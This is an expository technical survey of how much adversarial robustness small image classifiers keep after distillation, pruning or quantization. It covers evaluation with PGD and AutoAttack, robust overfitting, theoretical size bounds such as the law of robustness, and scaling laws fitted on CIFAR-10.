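# How much adversarial robustness small networks keep after compression

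## What robust accuracy measures and how networks are made smaller

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With images, the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. A picture of a frog still looks like a frog, but the classifier (a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) labels it a truck. Networks trained in the ordinary way have essentially no defence. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 94.65% of the unaltered test pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones.

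Some training methods make networks much more resistant to attack, especially adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. These methods work best on large networks, but phones, cars and drones need small ones because their memory and computing power are limited. Researchers therefore try to compress a large robust network into a small one that keeps most of its resistance. How much it keeps depends partly on how robustness is measured.

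### The perturbation budget and the two accuracies

An attacker with no limits could replace the picture of the frog with one of a truck, so every test sets a perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each value rise or fall by up to 8. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs, it is 4/255. These budgets are conventions, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted them for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The attacker may change every pixel at once and, in the standard setting, knows the whole network, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

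Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter. Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\epsilon$ for the budget. The image counts as correct only if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A perturbation of zero falls within the budget, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

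Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, and impractical for large ones. Testers instead run an attack, a search for a harmful perturbation $\delta$, and count the images on which it fails. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound loose. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these are often well below the true value.

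The practical ceiling is also lower than 100%, because an attack within the 8/255 budget sometimes changes an image's true label, which the budget is meant to prevent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a small study in which people classified the attacked images that had fooled the paper's best network. It estimates that roughly a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, which puts human accuracy near 90%, compared with 74% for that network.

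### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the network's output departs from the right label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximisation represents an attacker who finds the perturbation that most increases the loss for the current weights. Training performs the outer minimisation, adjusting the weights to reduce the average loss under these worst-case perturbations.

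Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the inner problem approximately. It starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how the loss responds to a small change in each one. It then moves every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls back anything that has strayed outside the budget, and repeats:

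$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

with $\Pi$ for the pulling back. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 such steps and tested with up to 20. Their network scored 50.0% against the 7-step attack and 45.8% against the 20-step one, so the number of steps belongs in any report of a result (hence "PGD-20"). The method is slow. With a ten-step attack, Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of a training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one.

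Raising robust accuracy tends to lower clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* with a toy problem, a line on which the correct label flips after every interval of length $\epsilon$. An attacker can fool a perfectly accurate classifier at every point. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right on only half the points, but it stays right on that half under attack because no attack can change its answer.

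They split robust error into natural error (the network is wrong on the clean image) and boundary error (it is right, but a wrong answer lies within the budget). Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

CE is cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. Here it penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image, without using the true label. The weight $\beta$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the original) controls how much the KL term counts relative to CE. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy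 from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### Why the attack has to match

Published robust accuracies come from different attacks, and the differences between attacks are large enough to hide the effects of compression. Zi and colleagues tested a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES. It scored 56.61% under 20-step PGD with the settings of Zhang and colleagues, 55.33% under 20-step PGD with the settings of Mądry and colleagues, and 53.08% under AutoAttack, now the standard strict test.

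Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that the tester has nothing to tune. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that shrinks its own step size when progress stalls, run on cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm run on a different loss, a ratio of differences between the network's raw class scores;
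- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

Croce and Hein give two reasons why plain PGD overestimates robustness. First, with a fixed step size, the search can get stuck on a plateau even if it runs for more steps. Second, cross-entropy guides the search poorly when the network is very confident. Multiplying all the network's raw scores by a large constant leaves every prediction unchanged, but the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD has no direction to move in. When they re-tested 49 networks from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8.

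The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy varies too much to estimate one from the other by subtracting a constant. Bartoldson and colleagues put the difference at about one point for their 40-step attack, while the WideResNet-34-10 above loses two to three and a half. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gap. The same network was trained twice with TRADES on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures, a hundred classes), changing only the random seed. One run scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other scored 28.7% and 10.4%, so the weaker network scored higher under PGD. The cause was gradient masking, in which the loss around each image becomes so jagged that gradients misdirect the attack, although the network is no harder to fool. Low numerical precision can produce a similar effect.

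Compression studies often compare networks whose robust accuracy differs by only a few points, so testing them with different attacks can reverse the ranking. Zi and colleagues' best ResNet-18 student, trained with the WideResNet-34-10 as its teacher, scored 55.94% under the milder PGD test and 51.49% under AutoAttack. The student appears to beat the teacher by 2.9 points if its PGD score is compared with the teacher's AutoAttack score, but it is 1.6 points worse when both are tested with AutoAttack.

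### Best checkpoint or last

In ordinary training, the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) is usually about as good as any. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this doesn't hold for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then dropped to 48.6% by the end, even as loss on the attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and saw it at every network width they tried.

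Early stopping explains some of the field's apparent progress. The published TRADES result relied on an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues also stopped plain adversarial training early, it did slightly better than TRADES.

Robust overfitting also changes how much distillation appears to help. Under AutoAttack, the distilled ResNet-18 of Zi and colleagues beat the same network after plain adversarial training by 5.7 points at the best checkpoint (51.49% against 45.83%) and by 7.7 points at the last (51.32% against 43.64%). The distilled network barely overfitted, so its larger lead at the last checkpoint is partly due to the other network's decline. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, use the difference in accuracy between the best and last checkpoints as a direct measure of robust overfitting.

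Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score is a mild form of cheating, because the test set then influences the result. It is also unnecessary, since Rice and colleagues lost 0.2 points when they chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images instead of the test set.

### Three ways to a smaller network

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. Those probabilities can be more informative than the label alone, since they include the probability the teacher assigns to each wrong class. In adversarial distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on attacked images. The student can have any architecture, so distillation can reduce parameters, storage and operations together.

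Pruning deletes weights from a large network, individually or in groups, and usually involves further training to recover lost accuracy. It reduces the number of parameters, and also storage if the file format skips the zeroed weights. It is less certain to reduce computation. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) points out that a pruned network is as deep as before and may run no faster.

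Quantization keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage to a quarter. The number of parameters and operations stays the same, though each operation may run faster on suitable hardware.

Four networks recur in this research. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic version. A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition, the elementary step of a network's arithmetic.

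| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image | Storage at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 187 million | 9 MB |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 1.1 billion | 45 MB |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million | 13.3 billion | 185 MB |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | about 77 billion (estimate) | 1,070 MB |

Goldblum and colleagues counted parameters and multiply-adds for the three smaller networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues give the parameter count of the largest. The estimate of 77 billion multiply-adds for the largest network scales up the WideResNet-34-10 figure in proportion to parameters, which is reasonable because the two networks have the same layout. Storage is four bytes per parameter.

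How much smaller a student network is depends on whether you count parameters or multiply-adds. MobileNetV2 has about a twentieth of the parameters of WideResNet-34-10 but needs only about a seventieth of the multiply-adds. Even when quantized to 8 bits, WideResNet-34-10 takes up five times the storage of an uncompressed MobileNetV2.

### Three measures of what survives

Let $T$ be the teacher's robust accuracy, $S$ the distilled student's, and $B$ that of the same small network trained without a teacher, all under one attack and one checkpoint rule. Then

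$$\text{teacher–student gap} = T - S, \qquad \text{share retained} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{S - B}{T - B}.$$

Goldblum and colleagues, for example, measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. Their TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 teacher scored 56.61%, a MobileNetV2 distilled from it scored 50.42%, and a MobileNetV2 with plain adversarial training scored 46.90%. The distilled network scored 6.2 points below its teacher and retained 89% of the teacher's robust accuracy. Distillation closed 36% of the gap between the MobileNetV2 with plain adversarial training and the teacher.

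The MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher already reaches 83% of the teacher's figure, so most of the 89% doesn't come from distillation. The share closed is a better guide to what distillation adds, but it is sensitive to the choice of $B$. Goldblum and colleagues also trained a MobileNetV2 with TRADES, which scored 44.79%. Using that score as $B$ raises the share closed to 48% for the same student. The stronger baseline gives a fairer comparison.

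The share closed is also meaningless when the teacher is less robust than the student trained without a teacher, because its denominator is then negative. In the same study, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored only 44.46%, below the MobileNetV2 that had no teacher, yet the MobileNetV2 distilled from that ResNet-18 reached 50.22%, which is 113% of its teacher's robustness. For pairs like that, the only sensible option is to report the three accuracies themselves.

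## What theory says about network size and robustness

In the last example, the distilled MobileNetV2 ended 6.2 points below its teacher. Perhaps a better training method would close that gap, or perhaps no network of that size can match the teacher. Theorists have studied the second possibility by proving lower bounds on the number of parameters a robust network needs.

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, theoretical bounds on network size range from about ten thousand parameters to more than any computer could store, largely because they use different definitions of robustness. Some require only that the network correctly label every point near each training image, while others require that its output change slowly as the input changes. The most demanding results concern robust accuracy on new images, which AutoAttack estimates.

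### Fitting the training images

A four-layer network can fit any labels on $n$ training points with a number of parameters proportional to $n$. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) studied how much more capacity a network needs to also label correctly every point within a distance $r$ of each training point. They measured capacity by the VC dimension of an architecture, the largest number of points on which it can produce every possible combination of two labels as its weights vary. An architecture that can robustly fit any $n$ points more than $2r$ apart must have a VC dimension of order $nd$, where $d$ is the number of input values per image, whereas order $n \log n$ is enough for fitting only the training points.

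The proof uses $n/2$ tiny clusters of points, far from one another. Each cluster has $d$ points, each shifted slightly from the centre along a different axis. For any labelling of these points, a plane separates the positives from the negatives. Because the cluster is tiny compared with $r$, one ball of radius $r$ can cover all the positives, and a second ball on the other side of the plane can cover all the negatives. The clusters therefore need $n$ balls in total, and by assumption the architecture can label $n$ separate balls in any way. It can then give the $nd/2$ points any labels, so its VC dimension is at least $nd/2$.

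This bound becomes much weaker when converted to a parameter count. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) explains that the VC dimension of a deep network can grow with the square of its parameter count, so a VC dimension of $nd$ implies only that the network has at least about $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters. CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images and $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ input values per image, which gives $\sqrt{nd} \approx 12{,}400$. MobileNetV2 has almost 200 times as many parameters. If the depth is fixed, the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count, and the requirement rises to nearly $nd$, which is about 154 million.

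The number of parameters needed for robust fitting also depends on how large the perturbations are. Kim and colleagues measure this by $\rho$, the perturbation radius divided by half the smallest distance between two differently labelled points. They proved that when $\rho$ is below $1/(5n\sqrt{d})$, robust fitting needs no more parameters than plain fitting, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10 this threshold is about one fourteen-millionth, far too small to matter in practice.

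At larger ratios, they found datasets for which the first layer of a fully connected network must have at least $\rho^2 \min(n-1, d)$ units. For a dataset of this kind with CIFAR-10's $n$ and $d$, $\rho = 1/2$ requires at least 768 units in the first layer. Those units have 2.4 million weights, about as many as the whole of MobileNetV2. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because MobileNetV2 is a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights across the image, and real photographs may be easier to fit than the datasets in the proof.

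### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, replaced the balls around training points with a smoothness requirement. The Lipschitz constant of a function, $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. If it is small, an attacker has to move an image a long way to change the output much. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

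- The labels $y_i$ are noisy. The variance of the label for a given image averages $\sigma^2 > 0$, and the network's mean squared error on the training set is below this by some amount $\gamma$, so it has memorised part of the noise.
- The images come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Under isoperimetry, any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property.
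- The output varies smoothly with the $p$ parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.

Then, with high probability, every function that the architecture can compute satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\gamma \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. With about $n$ parameters a network can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order $\sqrt{d}$. To bring that minimum down to a constant, it needs about $nd$ parameters.

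The proof is easiest to see with random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. Isoperimetry keeps a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ close to its average on most images, so the function cannot equal $+1$ on a large share of them and $-1$ on another large share. At least one of the two values has probability below roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that this function fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.

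An architecture with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^p$ noticeably different functions (again ignoring logarithms). The chance that any of them fits is at most the sum of the individual chances, about $e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$. That chance is negligible unless $p \ge nd/L^2$, or equivalently $L \ge \sqrt{nd/p}$.

The bound is close to the best possible. On well-spread data, a sum of $n$ smooth bumps, one centred on each training point, fits every label with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $n$ or $d$. This function can be described with $n(d+1)$ numbers.

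The limit on the size of the parameters is necessary in general, since a single number with enough digits could encode any function. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that violates the law of robustness in this way. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without this limit for two-layer networks with ReLU activations, the most common kind, though its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor.

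### The numbers for CIFAR-10

Here is $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for the four networks introduced earlier, with $nd$ at 154 million.

| Network | Parameters $p$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 8.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 3.7 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million | 1.8 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 0.76 |

Only the largest network has more than $nd$ parameters. The other three could still be robust, because the theorem leaves the constants open and nobody knows the right value of $d$. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. They cite estimates of a little over 10 for MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and about 40 for ImageNet, though they add that images packed into a small region can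 behave as if their dimension were higher.

For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke try effective dimensions from 15 to 150, which puts the predicted parameter count $nd$ between one and ten million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at three million, so the prediction is roughly right but somewhat high. The same range of dimensions for CIFAR-10 would put $nd$ between 0.75 and 7.5 million. MobileNetV2 falls inside that range and ResNet-18 above it. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of the robust networks of the time. They call their estimates highly speculative.

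The minimum Lipschitz constant for MobileNetV2 is about eleven times the minimum for WideResNet-70-16, whatever the value of $nd$. But a trained network's actual Lipschitz constant may be far above its minimum.

### Other data and other measures of smoothness

The law's bound depends heavily on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped this assumption and allowed any distribution on a bounded space. Smooth functions then no longer have to be nearly constant on most inputs, so the factor $d$ disappears and the bound weakens to $\sqrt{n/p}$. For MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 this is 0.15, so the weaker law does not rule out a robust network of that size. Wu and colleagues suggest that on the order of $n$ parameters may be enough for robust fitting, and point out that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. Their bound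 also holds for any measure of distance, including the largest change to a single pixel. Bubeck and Sellke proved theirs only for straight-line distance, but expect a version for pixel changes to hold too.

Wu and colleagues' second bound, of order $n^{1/d}$ for $n$ images of dimension $d$, applies to networks of every size. It matters only when $n$ is exponential in $d$. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of dimension 3,072, $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.004.

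*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) replaces isoperimetry with a weaker assumption that allows the data to concentrate less tightly. It still recovers the original $\sqrt{nd/p}$ if the architecture also meets a condition on its capacity.

The Lipschitz constant also suits regression better than classification. Multiplying a classifier's scores by ten multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten without changing any decision. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore measured robustness by the average distance from an image to the nearest point that gets a different label. They proved that when a classifier fits the training labels better than any function in its class can fit the population, this distance is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ in high dimensions. Again, keeping the distance large takes about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments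 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew with network width.

### Robust accuracy on new images

None of these results bounds robust test accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke described the relation between training error, smoothness and robust test error as an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses. The argument applies to a network that has fitted some of the label noise. If its Lipschitz constant is small, perturbations barely change its output, so its robust training loss is low as well. Its test loss can't fall below the noise level $\sigma^2$, which leaves a gap between robust training and robust test loss. A family of functions that allows such a gap must be fairly complex, which gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

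The bound is again of order $n^{1/d}$. It depends on the size of the perturbation only when More and colleagues restrict the family to functions with low error, and it does not directly contain the parameter count $p$ with or without that restriction. They note that $p$ enters only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry, so their work does not yet connect network size to robust test accuracy.

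*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) directly links network size to robustness. It shows that about $nd$ non-zero weights are enough for a ReLU network to be robust at all $n$ training images of dimension $d$, if the classes are far enough apart. Robustness on new images can require a much larger network. The paper constructs pairs of classes that a single plane separates, but on which a ReLU network's robust test error stays above a fixed constant unless the network's size is exponential in $d$.

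Li and colleagues construct a grid of points lying almost on a plane, with each point very slightly above or below it. The side, which can be chosen at random, determines the point's label. Without an attacker, the plane itself separates the two labels perfectly. But an attacker can push any point back onto the plane, so a robust network must give the right label to the grid positions on the plane itself, where the labels follow no pattern. If the grid has $K$ positions along each of $d-1$ axes, the network must be able to store nearly arbitrary labels for $K^{d-1}$ positions. Known limits on VC dimension imply that this requires exponentially many parameters.

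With five grid positions per axis and $d = 3{,}072$, the formula gives a network size of about $10^{358}$. This is a worst case, since the theorem guarantees only that some pair of classes is this hard. Photographs have far more structure, and Li and colleagues also treat data on a smooth surface with only $k$ dimensions. For such data, the upper and lower bounds on the required network size are both exponential in $k$.

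The lower bound may be very low for realistic values. Suppose $k$ is 30 for CIFAR-10, in line with estimates for other image collections, and the classes are just far enough apart for a budget of 8/255. The formula then gives about 900 parameters, ignoring the unknown constant. Li and colleagues conjecture that poor robust test accuracy reflects the limited expressive power of practical networks. The theorem is consistent with this conjecture but gives no reason to think that MobileNetV2 in particular is too small.

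### Too little data instead of too small a network

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, offer a rival explanation in which network size plays no part. Their data model has two classes, each a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. They set the spread of the clouds so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on clean inputs. If an adversary can change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, learning a robust classifier needs at least on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, and on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm and every kind of model, so a larger network can't reduce the number of examples below it.

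The reason is that a small training set leaves the centre $\theta$ uncertain. The learner's best estimate of it, $z$, stays close to zero when there is little data. The attacker subtracts $z$ from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Given only the training data, the two classes are then indistinguishable, so no classifier can do better on average than a coin toss. The attack is within the budget as long as no coordinate of $z$ exceeds $\epsilon$. More data makes the estimate larger and more accurate, until the attack exceeds the budget.

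With enough training examples, a very small classifier is robust in this model. It is a linear function whose $d$ weights are the average of the training inputs, after flipping the sign of inputs labeled negative. For CIFAR-10's dimension, it would have 3,072 weights. The Gaussian clouds and the grid of Li and colleagues are both artificial and lead to opposite conclusions about size, so the answer for photographs depends on which of the two they resemble more.

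Schmidt and colleagues also show that the data requirement depends heavily on how the inputs are distributed. In a second model, every input value is $+1$ or $-1$ before the attack. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. They suggest this is why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding layer improved robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

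On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network fitted the whole training set under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Since the network had enough capacity to fit the training images, the problem was that it failed to generalize. A bigger network might still have generalized better, which experiments could test by varying size and data separately.

The two explanations are also linked, because $n$ appears in the law of robustness. Doubling the number of noisy training images doubles $nd$, so a network needs twice as many parameters to fit them all as smoothly as before. If robustness requires more data, a small network may be less able to use the extra data.

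### Consequences for compressed networks

The law of robustness covers every function that an architecture can compute, however the weights were found. The same bound therefore applies to a student with $p$ parameters whether or not it learned from a teacher. Bubeck and Sellke also proved a version for networks with only $s$ non-zero weights out of $p$, where $s$ replaces $p$ apart from a logarithmic factor. They conclude that distillation cannot avoid the law, though the sparse version fits pruning even more closely. A WideResNet-34-10 pruned to 5% of its weights keeps 2.3 million and has about the same bound as MobileNetV2.

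Von Berg and colleagues state their theorem for a finite set of classifiers and note that it covers quantized networks, with the logarithm of the number of classifiers in place of $p$. A network with $p$ weights of $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{bp}$ forms, so the relevant size is the total number of bits needed to store the weights. By this measure, an 8-bit WideResNet-34-10 is still much larger than an uncompressed MobileNetV2.

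The law does not apply to a compressed network that doesn't fit the noise in its labels. Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as one way to avoid fitting this noise, and cite results from Rice and colleagues in support. Distillation might be another, because training on a teacher's probabilities rewards a student network less for memorising wrong labels. If so, a teacher could help a small network stay robust without contradicting any of these theorems.

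The proofs can't show whether distillation improves robustness. Goldblum and colleagues trained two MobileNetV2 networks, one with distillation and one with plain adversarial training. Both have the same $n$, $d$ and $p$, and so the same value of 8.2 in the table, but the distilled network is 3.5 points more robust. The difference comes from training, which the proofs leave out. Explaining it requires a model of how a student network learns, such as the two-layer model of distillation discussed later.

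## Adversarial training at different network and dataset sizes

Researchers measure how robustness depends on network size by training networks of several sizes in the same way and comparing them. The better experiments also vary the number of training images, because too little data can be mistaken for too little capacity.

### The first size experiments

Mądry and colleagues began on MNIST with a tiny convolutional network. It had 2 filters (small patterns of weights that slide across the image) in its first layer, 4 in its second, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They kept doubling all three numbers and trained each size of network separately on clean images, images attacked with a single gradient step, and images attacked with PGD. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is a large budget when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

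The smallest networks could learn MNIST from clean images, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. This is right for only about a tenth of the digits but, as in the toy problem of Zhang and colleagues, a network that small can't do better under attack.

After four doublings the network had 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units, the size Mądry and colleagues used for their main MNIST results. It kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack. Yet they found that only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters were active after training, and each had a single non-zero weight. A much narrower first layer could have done the same computation. The extra width may therefore have helped training find a robust solution that a smaller network could also represent. If so, a small network might reach that solution with a better training signal, such as one from a teacher network.

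One CIFAR-10 experiment compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times wider. The wide version has roughly a hundred times as many weights, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the product of its input and output widths.

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | clean images | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Wide | clean images | 95.2% | 3.5% |
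| Narrow | PGD-attacked images | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD-attacked images | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, size made almost no difference to robustness. With adversarial training, the wide network gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy.

That small gain probably reflects the training set of 50,000 images as much as the networks. Several RobustBench entries from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) help separate the two. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% and a WideResNet-34-20, about half as deep, reached 56.82%. With extra real images, the WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.87% and a much smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76%, which is 5.6 points higher than the WideResNet-70-16 trained without them.

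### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training that account for data quality. They trained eight WideResNets, from 6 million parameters (WideResNet-28-4) to 316 million (WideResNet-82-16), on 5 million to 100 million images.

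CIFAR-10 has far too few photographs for these experiments, so the images came from generative models trained on real pictures. With a few exceptions, each network saw each image only once. Bartoldson and colleagues also varied image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower FID scores are better, and their generators' scores ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

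For $N$ parameters and $D$ images, the law is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'.$$

$L$ is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term is the loss due to limited size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and $E'$ is what remains when both are unlimited. The fit gave $A = 6.69$, $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$. The other two constants depend on image quality:

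$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss into accuracy by fitting a straight line, in which each 0.01 increase in loss lowers accuracy under the same attack by about 0.75 points. The table below applies both fits to the smallest and largest networks in the study and to three parameter counts from earlier sections.

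| Parameters | Size term $A/N^{\alpha}$ | Accuracy lost to limited size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 0.158 | 11.8 points |
| 11.2 million (as in ResNet-18) | 0.136 | 10.2 points |
| 46.2 million (as in WideResNet-34-10) | 0.097 | 7.3 points |
| 267 million (WideResNet-70-16) | 0.064 | 4.8 points |
| 316 million | 0.061 | 4.6 points |

Increasing the network from 6 to 316 million parameters (53-fold) adds about 7.3 points, while increasing the training set from 5 to 100 million of the best images (20-fold) adds about 8.1.

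With an unlimited network size and unlimited perfect images, only $E = 0.48$ remains, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. With images from the best generator in the study, accuracy reaches at most about 84%. Both accuracies are extrapolations well beyond any network trained so far. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, also near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data.

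The law is least reliable for small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded every run with fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good images from the fit. Small networks underfit in those runs, and the smallest had a higher loss than the law predicts. Including the runs barely changes the constants, and the difference between 6 and 316 million parameters stays at about 7.2 points. But the formula adds the size and data terms, so it cannot describe a network too small to benefit from more data. It probably underestimates the loss of small networks trained on a lot of data.

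### Trading size for more images

The same law shows how far extra training can make up for a smaller network. Bartoldson and colleagues found that training takes about $7822ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with the usual estimate of $6ND$ for language models. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine in this difference, and most of the rest comes from a convolutional network applying each weight at many places in the image.

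For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B'/D^{\beta}$. Suppose a network of this optimal size shrinks to a fraction $\omega$ of its parameters. Its size term grows, and the data term has to fall by the same amount to keep the loss unchanged. The number of images must then increase by the factor

$$\omega_D = \Big(1 - \tfrac{\beta}{\alpha}\,(\omega^{-\alpha}-1)\Big)^{-1/\beta}.$$

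With the fitted constants, this gives:

| Size relative to the optimum | Images needed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 1/4 | 7.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 1/8 | 67 times | 8.4 times |
| 1/20 | no number is enough | – |

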